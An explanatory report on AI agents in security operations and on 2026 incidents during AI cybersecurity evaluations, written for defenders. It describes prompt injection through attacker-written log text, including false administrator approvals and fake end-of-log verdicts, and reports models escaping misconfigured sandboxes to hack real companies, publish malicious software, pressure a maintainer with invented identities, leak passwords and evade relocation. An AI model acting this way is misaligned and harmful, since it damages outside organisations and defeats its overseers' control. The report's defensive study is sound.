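In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated intrusions each. Every intrusion starts with a phishing email. The attacker then uses stolen credentials, moves to another computer, gains access to data and tries to send it out. The attacker keeps advancing while the agent investigates. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block web domains, reset user accounts and submit a report.

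| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Actions for which it first fetched trusted evidence | Average step of its first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The second column of figures counts incidents, so if an agent isolates the attacker's computer and one innocent computer, the whole incident counts against it. The evidence column counts actions, and an action qualifies only if the agent had already fetched trustworthy evidence about its target. Isolating a computer the agent has never investigated does not qualify, even if the agent knows an attack is under way.

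This seems to be what happened. All four models named the real threat correctly when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. For each correct action, they took about 0.43 wrong ones. (Barnes calls this ratio the "blast radius", which is not the term's usual meaning.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful mainly because it acted less often. It took a wrong action in 18 of the 25 incidents in which it acted (72%), compared with 26 of 37 (70%) for DeepSeek. Waiting longer before the first action did not make the actions much more accurate.

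The scoring did not penalize failing to act, so an agent that did nothing would have had a perfect record on wrong actions. It also capped the penalty for wrong actions. As a result, DeepSeek earned the highest overall score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest incidents with a wrong action. A team that chose a model by its overall score would have overlooked that difference in wrong actions.

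The simulation covers only one type of attack, and its instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes didn't test human analysts, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. The sample is so small that Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Barnes also lists 20 standard scenarios in one place and 40 in another, so some incidents may have been repeats.

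Newer models have replaced all four, but they still seem better at finding an intrusion than at responding to it. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised computers and asked each for a report and a repair plan. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest, which is the opposite of the error in OpenSec. They also only wrote plans, so a SOC can't tell from this result whether newer agents have stopped isolating uncompromised computers.

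### Text that attackers write into the logs

A containment agent has to read logs that include web requests, usernames and other text the attacker chose. The attacker can therefore put instructions to the agent in the same request that carries the attack.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested such planted text on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, using synthetic logs. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless. But when the planted text was a claim that the SOC's administrator had approved the entry, the model labelled 68% of malicious entries as harmless.

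Marking each log field as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Adding further defences to the marking didn't help. The rate was 22% with a keyword filter and 33% when software restricted the model's answer to fixed labels.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. The researchers planted a fake end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict that the entry was harmless. In 96% of cases, the model's summary then left out the attack, played it down or repeated the verdict. When the model was restricted to fixed answer templates, this still happened in 38% of cases. An analyst who relies on such a summary to approve a containment action cannot spot the problem without opening the original entry.

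These rates apply to one weak model and a fixed set of phrases. Newer models may resist more of these phrases, but an attacker who can experiment may find more effective ones. OpenSec shows a similar pattern in stronger models. Obvious commands influenced the agent in at most 7% of incidents, while text written to fit the investigation did so in 15% to 25%. Barnes counted an agent as influenced if any tool call contained a name found only in the planted text, so merely searching the logs for a planted domain could have counted.

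Planted text can hide a real attack or lead the agent to act against an innocent target. An attacker may not need to write an instruction. Someone who types the finance director's username with a hundred wrong passwords creates log entries that look like an attack on that account. If the agent responds by disabling the account, the attacker has locked out the director without breaking into anything. A filter that looks for instructions can't catch this, because the log entries contain none and accurately record what happened.

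### A closed list of actions

Some planted text will get past any filter, so the design also has to limit what a misled agent can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent never writes a command, for example when it is investigating repeated failed logins from one address.

1. The SIEM groups the related events into one incident and adds the computer involved and a severity score.
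2. A filter, itself a language model, checks the log text before the agent reads it. It passes text that describes an attack and blocks text that contains instructions.
3. The agent chooses an intent from a closed list: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script built from a template. It adds an argument, in this case the address to block.
4. Ordinary software confirms that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. For this intent, the argument must be a properly written network address.
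5. The software inserts the argument into a fixed template for the computer's operating system, which produces the firewall command.
6. A final check confirms that the command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could add a second command. A small program on the target computer then runs it.

The software also limits how many actions it runs at a time and how soon it can repeat an action against the same target. An agent with an open command line could erase a disk while trying to block an address, but this agent can only misuse the listed actions.

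Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 200 log entries with planted text and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the planted texts, while the system with the filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary entry (0.1%). The median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to about 14 seconds, because an entry that passes needs three calls to a language model. A lighter version cut the delay to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the planted texts.

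These results measure only the filter, not the closed list. The planted texts were also unrealistic. The researchers took all 200 from general collections of requests that chatbots should refuse and inserted them into log entries. A real attacker would more likely write something like the false approval that misled GPT-4o-mini, and only ten of the 200 texts imitated a system message.

Blocked entries should go to an analyst, who can treat the planted text as evidence of an attack. If the software dropped these entries instead, an attacker could hide an attack by planting an obvious instruction in the entries that record it.

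### A valid command aimed at the wrong target

Koutidis and colleagues then staged three attacks on a working system. The agent proposed 41 actions from 54 alerts. None ran, because the system required manual approval.

In the first attack, someone guessed passwords from one address, and the agent correctly proposed blocking that address all 36 times. In the second, it correctly chose to stop a malicious process but took the process's identifier from the wrong field. The software's checks would have rejected the command because the argument had the wrong form. In the third, the attacker was using a stolen account. The agent should have disabled the account, but four times it proposed blocking the attacker's address instead.

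Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained. That is reasonable for the malformed identifier, but the proposed address blocks were valid commands. If one had run, the attacker could have logged in again from another address with the same stolen account.

A wrong target can also pass the software's checks, which confirm that the argument is an address but not that the address belongs to the attacker. It might belong to the company's own payroll server or to the internet connection that the whole office shares. The software therefore needs information from a source other than the agent about what each computer does, who owns each account and which services depend on them. It can then exclude some targets from automatic action, such as the servers that handle everyone's logins, the backup system and the administrator accounts kept for emergencies.

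Microsoft Defender, a security product that can contain attacks automatically, lets customers exclude accounts, groups of computers and addresses from its automated responses. But Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against doing so because it weakens protection against serious attacks. Microsoft argues that attackers seek out a company's most critical systems, and that harmless activity sets off fewer alerts on those systems, so an alert there is more likely to be genuine.

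A good compromise is to exclude critical systems from the broadest actions but still allow narrow ones. For example, the agent might not be allowed to isolate the payroll server but could block one suspicious computer from connecting to it. The exclusion has to cover every way of triggering the same action. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, excluding an account in Defender for Identity doesn't protect it from responses that a customer's own detection rules trigger.

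The software should also limit how many targets the agent can act on, because automation can repeat one error across many computers. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. Computers running Windows XP in many organisations restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If an agent can isolate only five computers an hour without approval, a similar error would cut off at most five in that hour. The software should alert an analyst as soon as the agent reaches the limit, because the cause could be a real, fast-moving attack.

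### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for SOCs, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Investigate every alert and carry out every response |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make each decision and act on it |
| 2 | Prepares responses and runs routine ones | Approve critical actions, such as isolating an important server |
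| 3 | Blocks addresses and isolates computers by itself | Supervise, and step in when a case is unusual |
| 4 | Handles incidents from detection to recovery | Set policy and audit the results |

They also give a formula for how much autonomy, A, a task should have:

**A = 1 − (λ<sub>1</sub>C + λ<sub>2</sub>R)(1 − T)**

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set how much complexity and risk count. Autonomy falls as a task becomes more complex or risky, and rises with trust.

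The formula lets high trust outweigh high risk. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, a task with the highest possible complexity and risk still gets an A of 0.9, which falls within Level 4. Trust depends partly on past performance, and an agent can build a good record on hundreds of laptops without anyone learning how it would handle the payroll server. Setting a level for each combination of action and target is safer. The same agent could then work at Level 3 for laptops and Level 2 for servers.

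Describing the approval rules in the prompt doesn't reliably keep an agent at Level 2. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. Two of the five types of action a plan could include, isolating a computer and restoring one, needed approval. When the prompt included the rules, the share of plans with an unapproved action fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program that checked the finished plans removed all 466 unapproved actions.

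The study had no direct records of who approved what. The 466 actions match, in type and number, the 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the models proposed but the analysts had not carried out, so "unapproved" seems to have meant that the analysts hadn't taken the same action. The plans were also only suggestions for an analyst to review, so the percentages probably overstate the danger. But the same rules had opposite effects on two models, which is a strong reason to enforce them outside the model.

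### The case for acting without approval

An attacker can act while a request waits for approval. This is a serious argument, and the main one, for products that contain attacks automatically.

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident. It identifies which computers and accounts the attacker controls, then contains them without human approval. Microsoft says, based on data from real use, that at least 99% of the detections behind these actions are correct. The company first runs new detectors in an audit mode that takes no action, then releases them gradually. Customers can undo every action.

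Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a malicious script ran on an employee's workstation. Defender isolated the workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert, before any analyst had to act. The isolation blocked every connection except the one to the security service, so analysts could still investigate and release the computer remotely. The isolation was also set to end automatically. At the time of Microsoft's announcement, automatic isolation applied only to workstations, where a mistake usually affects one person.

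The security company Darktrace offers automatic responses of different strengths. The mildest blocks one type of connection, a stronger one limits a device to its normal activity, and the strongest cuts off all the device's traffic. Customers can restrict these responses to certain times, devices or events. Many customers start in a "human confirmation" mode, where a person must approve each response, and switch to fully automatic responses within weeks.

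Two of the company's case reports describe attacks on customers who had kept human approval. In one, Darktrace says that an infected device downloaded more attack software while the product waited for confirmation. In automatic mode, the product would have blocked the device's outgoing connections for an hour, giving the security team time to get back online. In the other, Darktrace recommended action against a ransomware attack at 8:03 am and stronger action at 8:43. Without approval, the product did not act, and the attack eventually encrypted files from at least 40 devices.

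Both companies are promoting their own products and choose which incidents to publish, so they have little reason to describe a case in which a customer's analyst prevented a wrong isolation. The 99% figure comes only from Microsoft. It excludes attacks that Defender missed, and it gives a wrongly isolated laptop the same weight as a wrongly disabled administrator account. The 128 seconds don't cover the whole attack, because the user had opened the malicious file sometime in the hour before the first alert.

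Even so, the cases show that requiring approval for everything can be dangerous. They are weaker evidence for giving a language-model agent the same freedom as Defender. Defender relies on many specialised detectors that Microsoft tests individually, whereas the agents in OpenSec chose their own searches and targets. About 70% of those agents' containment actions were correct, far below the 99% that Microsoft claims, although the two figures come from very different settings.

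A team that does want approval has to check that its settings require it. In Defender, the "semi" automation levels require approval for some or all ordinary repairs, but Microsoft notes that automatic attack disruption can still act on those computers without approval. An administrator who went by the name alone would wrongly expect to approve those actions first.

### A suspicious login on a payroll server

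Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, work through an incident in which a finance employee's account, on the employee's usual workstation, suddenly requests access to a finance database server it has never used. Their system scores each possible response:

**Score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact**

Containment is a measure of how well the action would stop the attack, and both quantities run from 0 to 1. Isolating the workstation scores 0.599, so the system recommends it over disabling the account (0.498) or only monitoring events (0.105). Roy and Singh tested the system only in a dry run, with simplified estimates of business impact.

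The score leaves out the chance that there is no attack. If containment has value only when the attack is real, isolating the workstation is better than monitoring when the chance of an attack is above about 8%. For a database server with the same containment value but a business impact of 0.9 instead of 0.15, the chance would have to be above 50%. Isolating a target that matters more to the business should therefore require stronger evidence.

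The system also ruled out a harmless misconfiguration because its map of the network showed no service or scheduled task linked to the employee, but the map might have been out of date.

A similar, invented incident shows how the controls work together. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, someone logs in to the payroll server with a clerk's account, from a workstation that has never connected to it. Salaries go out on Monday. The agent concludes that an attacker has stolen the clerk's password and proposes isolating the server.

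The server is on the exclusion list, so the software rejects the agent's request and returns the reason. The agent then proposes the narrower action of blocking connections from that workstation to the server.

Before the software allows the block, it checks for two pieces of evidence itself. The server's log must show that the login succeeded, because anyone can create a failed login by typing the clerk's username. A second source must also support the suspicion, or the software sends the case to an analyst without blocking anything. Here, the second source was EDR software, which recorded a password-stealing tool on the workstation at 1:55.

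The block lasts for 30 minutes, and everyone else can still use the payroll server. If the agent is wrong, one person working at an odd hour temporarily loses access. If it is right, the attacker can't continue on the payroll server from that workstation but may still reach other computers from it, so someone has to follow up quickly.

Meanwhile, the on-call analyst receives a request to isolate the workstation and disable the clerk's account. The request includes the original log entries, the workstation's owner and a warning that Monday's payroll depends on the clerk. The analyst phones the clerk. If the clerk was asleep at the time of the activity, the analyst approves both actions and arranges for a colleague to run the payroll. If the clerk had borrowed a colleague's workstation to finish some work, the analyst removes the block and asks about the tool that EDR found.

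If the analyst doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software calls a second one. If nobody has decided after 30 minutes, it renews the narrow block but takes no wider action. The SOC also has to make sure that other software doesn't undo the response. Microsoft warns that a program that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account could reactivate one that attack disruption has disabled.

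### Weighing delay against error

The general rule for asking compares the cost of a review with the errors it prevents. During an attack, the team also has to count what the attacker can do while the request waits. Acting first and asking afterwards makes sense when

**p × D > (1 − p) × W**

Here, p is the chance that the attack is real and D is the damage the action would prevent before an analyst answers. W is the harm a wrong action would do before someone reverses it.

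Suppose there is a 30% chance that the payroll login is an attack, and an attacker could do $50,000 of damage in the 20 minutes before the analyst responds. An immediate action that prevents all of the damage would save $15,000 on average. Wrongly blocking one workstation from the server might cost $200, or $140 on average, given the 70% chance that the login is legitimate. Wrongly isolating the payroll server might delay everyone's salary and cost $100,000, or $70,000 on average. So the software should immediately block the workstation from the server and let a person decide whether to isolate the server.

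The narrow block also makes it safer to wait for the analyst. If the block prevents 80% of the damage, only $10,000 remains at risk, or $3,000 on average, so isolating the server before the analyst answers would save much less.

Different evidence can reverse the decision. If EDR software detects a program rapidly encrypting files on the payroll server itself, the chance of an attack might be 95% and the damage over the next 20 minutes $2 million. Isolating the server would then save $1.9 million on average, against an expected cost of $5,000 from a mistake. The team could therefore authorize the software in advance to lift a server's exclusion when EDR detects mass encryption on it.

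## Testing the controls and responding when they fail

A control protects a system only if it works as its designers think it does. In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models they believed were isolated could reach the open internet.

### Isolation that wasn't there

The models were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such a test is safe only if the model can't reach a real company. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

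Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access. In six of them, models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models could reach the internet.

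In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

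Irregular had also tested models for other developers, including Meta. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the company's internal systems.

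Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. OpenAI reported another Irregular test in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

### What the models took the real systems to be

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. On that account, the incidents were misreadings caused largely by a false statement in the prompt. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

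The three models had also made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the task because the company was reachable and had the right name. The research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

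To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to publishing the malicious software. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably made it abandon that route.

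Anthropic concludes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were too willing to risk harm to complete a task, though it found no sign that they had goals beyond the task. A team therefore can't rely on an agent to notice a missing boundary, even when the agent has the evidence. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

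### Three kinds of control failure

In the Irregular tests, people had misconfigured a boundary, whereas OpenAI's agents got past one that was in place. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* makes the same distinction. A control can also fail when every boundary works, because the agent chooses the wrong permitted action.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

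AISI found no resulting harm. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed.

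TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a similar failure during an ordinary office task. A coding assistant needed one access token from a settings file, but it read the whole file, which also held production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service. The security company NordLayer observed this in ten sessions over three weeks.

| Failure | Example | How a team can find it beforehand | Repair |
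|---|---|---|---|
| Someone configured the boundary wrongly | Irregular's tests | Try forbidden actions from inside the sandbox | Correct the settings |
| The agent got past the boundary | OpenAI's agents in July | Have experts, or a closely supervised model, try to break out | Fix the flaw and add a second boundary |
| The agent chose an allowed action wrongly | AISI's tests and the settings file | Give the agent misleading inputs and dummy targets | Narrow the permissions or add a checkpoint |

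### A test procedure

The table below lists tests for an agent in ordinary use. The time limits are examples that a team would adapt to its own systems.

| Test | When | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| From inside the sandbox, try to read a forbidden file, write outside the workspace and connect to an unapproved address | Before every run | Every attempt fails and appears in a log outside the sandbox, while matching permitted actions succeed |
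| Give the agent misleading but harmless inputs | Before launch and after any change to the model, prompt or tools | The agent checks the facts, asks or stops, and no dummy target suffers damage |
| Plant dangerous requests that can't run | At irregular intervals | Reviewers catch enough of them to justify the cost of review |
| Use the stop control in the middle of a task | Before launch, then monthly | All activity ends within ten seconds and no queued action runs later |
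| Restore a snapshot | Weekly | The restored copy works and is ready within the time the business can tolerate |

The boundary test has to run in the same environment as the agent, with the same settings. In the Irregular tests, everyone involved believed the environment was sealed, so a check of the plans would have found nothing wrong. A single attempt to connect from inside would have succeeded and exposed the error. The team should use a file with no real secrets and an address it controls, so that a failed test does no damage. The test should also attempt permitted actions, because a broken test program could fail at forbidden actions even if the boundary doesn't block them.

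In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers of its less restricted models to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only permitted connection is to the model. Testers should also have the model examine the configuration and then try to escape, after telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise this test closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox.

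Teams that run several agents should also check whether an agent in one sandbox can leave text that an agent in another will read. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in shared storage. Testing each sandbox on its own could miss this.

The misleading inputs can come from the team's inventory of possible errors. A coding agent might receive a request to cancel a job when two jobs have almost the same name. A triage agent might receive a log entry from a simulated attack with a false note that an administrator approved it. The team should record separately whether the agent recognised the problem and whether the control stopped the action. If the sandbox blocks the agent's attempt to delete the wrong dummy database, the team should record a pass for the sandbox and a failure for the agent.

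Fictional targets need names that can't belong to anyone. Internet addresses ending in ".test" are suitable because that ending is permanently reserved for testing.

These tests can cause harm if they run before the boundary test. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, finding official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark they had been asked about. In three hours, they sent 36,411 requests to a test page Epoch had prepared. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't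 confirm this independently.

Impossible tasks are still useful in testing, because agents encounter them in real work when a service is down or a permission is missing. Anthropic has added one to the tests it runs before each release. These tasks should run only in a sealed environment. Every other test should have a permitted way to finish, which Anthropic and AISI now check.

Anthropic also advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the claim is false and may mislead the agent, but the instruction still applies. An instruction is still no substitute for an enforced boundary. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before its next step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder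 came three turns earlier.

Reviewers pass the planted-request test if their true catch rate is very probably above the rate at which review breaks even, which was 20% in the earlier example. Catching 15 of 30 planted requests would be enough, but catching 8 of 30 (27%) would not, because the true rate could easily be below 20%.

The stop control needs testing under realistic conditions, with several processes running and a user who types whatever comes to mind, as Yue did when OpenClaw was deleting her email. A SOC also has to check how stopping the agent affects containment actions already in force. If the agent's software renews a 30-minute block on an attacker, the block will expire after that software stops, so an analyst must be able to extend it by hand.

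### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a control fails with probability p each time, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05**

For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3, and the bound is

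**p ≈ 3/n**

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

Catching all 300 attacks suggested earlier for a triage agent would therefore still allow a miss rate of up to about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If one of the 300 trials fails, this upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the team then repairs the fault, it has to restart the count because the earlier trials tested a different control.

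AISI's results show why a small number of clean runs is weak evidence that a model won't take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, so their average rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Four of Anthropic's six harmful runs came from a single evaluation, so thousands of clean runs of other evaluations would have revealed nothing about that one. The calculation is also of little use for predicting attacks, because attackers look for the one input that works instead of choosing inputs at random.

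Tests of an agent need repeating because the same model can act differently from one run to the next. A firewall rule normally handles the same connection attempt the same way every time, so making the attempt 300 times proves little more than making it once. Trying each route out of the sandbox once, and again after every change, is more useful. Remote tools need regular retesting even if the team changes nothing, because their owners can alter how they behave after a customer has approved them, as Anthropic warns.

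Testing the boundary directly is also far more efficient than waiting for an agent to find a gap. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic first searched involved an intrusion. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 99% chance of containing no intrusions, while a single connection attempt from the misconfigured environment would have revealed the gap.

### Monitoring from outside the sandbox

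Tests before a run can't catch everything, so someone has to monitor the agent while it works. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that nobody fully monitored the agents in real time in the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI cases. AISI noticed unusual data transfers through general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began.

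Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the runs had finished.

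Its new evaluation monitor works in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has also added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately if a model in training accesses the internet in ways it shouldn't, according to a company executive quoted by Willison.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had analysed. The new live monitors reliably detected the harmful behaviour, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. At least one monitor should therefore use network and system records from outside the sandbox rather than the agent's explanations. For example,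 an alarm could go off whenever an environment that should have no connections makes one, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The live monitors did well on incidents that Anthropic already understood, so they may not do as well on a new kind of failure.

When an agent is allowed to use the internet, the monitor also has to check its actions against what the task permits. In October 2026, The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. An alarm for unusual traffic volumes could easily miss 20 web forms. A monitor that compared the agents' actions with their task could have flagged the applications.

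Searches of old records can miss incidents as well. Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of runs that included a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Including known cases in a search is useful because a search that misses them will probably miss new ones too.

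### A log that shows what the agent knew

A list of commands shows what an agent did but seldom why. If planted text in a tool's output misleads an agent into sending out data, Anthropic notes, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. To reconstruct a misreading, investigators need:

- everything the model received at each step, including tool outputs and any summary that replaced earlier messages
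- the model's stated reasoning and its exact tool calls
- the model version, sandbox settings and permissions in force at the time
- each approval, with the information that the reviewer saw
- network and system records from outside the sandbox

In the branch case, such a log would show whether the list of remote branches included their owners' names. If the names were there, the agent ignored evidence that colleagues were using the branches, and the team should consider a stricter checkpoint. If they were missing, the team can change the tool to include them.

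A complete log also lets investigators restart the model from a chosen step and change one piece of information, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the agent no longer makes the mistake, that information probably contributed to it.

Questioning the agent afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at different points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged this in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Investigators should log the agent's stated reasoning but compare it with the evidence the agent had.

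The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it. It will contain any secrets the agent read, so only a few people should have access to it.

### The order of response

Suppose a containment agent in a SOC mistakes a nightly backup program for ransomware. It isolates five laptops, the most it is allowed to isolate in an hour, before the analyst on call notices the mistake.

The analyst first stops the agent with a control outside the model. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an anonymous playbook, warns against sending messages to correct an agent under an attacker's influence, because the agent may ignore or misuse them. The analyst then confirms that no processes are still running and no requests are queued. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. If the agent works in a disposable container, pausing the container is better than deleting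 it, since deletion would destroy evidence.

Next, the analyst revokes the stopped agent's credentials, because another copy of the agent or an attacker might still use them. In Claude Cowork, each virtual machine has its own credential, which Anthropic says can be revoked without affecting the user's. The team should also replace every secret the agent could read, unless reliable records show that the agent didn't read it. In NordLayer's case, that would mean changing every password in the settings file.

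The team then copies the paused container and the logs to separate storage to preserve the evidence. It revokes the credentials first because copying can take hours, during which they would otherwise still work.

Evidence from an incident can also be dangerous if an agent reads it. After the staged exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic staff shared the malicious prompt in the company's chat system. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked it up. If investigators use an agent to read the logs, it should have no tools that can change anything or send data out.

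The analyst then checks each laptop for signs of a real attack before releasing it, since the agent may have been wrong about only some of them. If the same misreading could have led the agent to close alerts wrongly, the team reopens those alerts. The team may also need to restore the agent's saved memory to an earlier version. Anthropic warns that a planted instruction in memory loads again each time the agent starts. A false belief that the backup program is ransomware would persist in the same way. The agent should restart only after the team has fixed the cause and repeated the boundary tests.

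Finally, the team notifies everyone affected, in this case the five laptop users and the people responsible for the backups. If an agent has entered another organisation's systems or exposed its data, a second person should start notifying that organisation as soon as the agent has stopped, because the organisation may need to change its own credentials. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. AISI contacted GitHub, where most of the unsanctioned activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

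Companies disagree about whether to also tell the public. Google knew about its incidents in July but didn't disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Willison. Google argued that public disclosure wasn't warranted because its model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. But disclosure helps other companies find the same fault. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents because OpenAI had published an account of the attack on Hugging Face.
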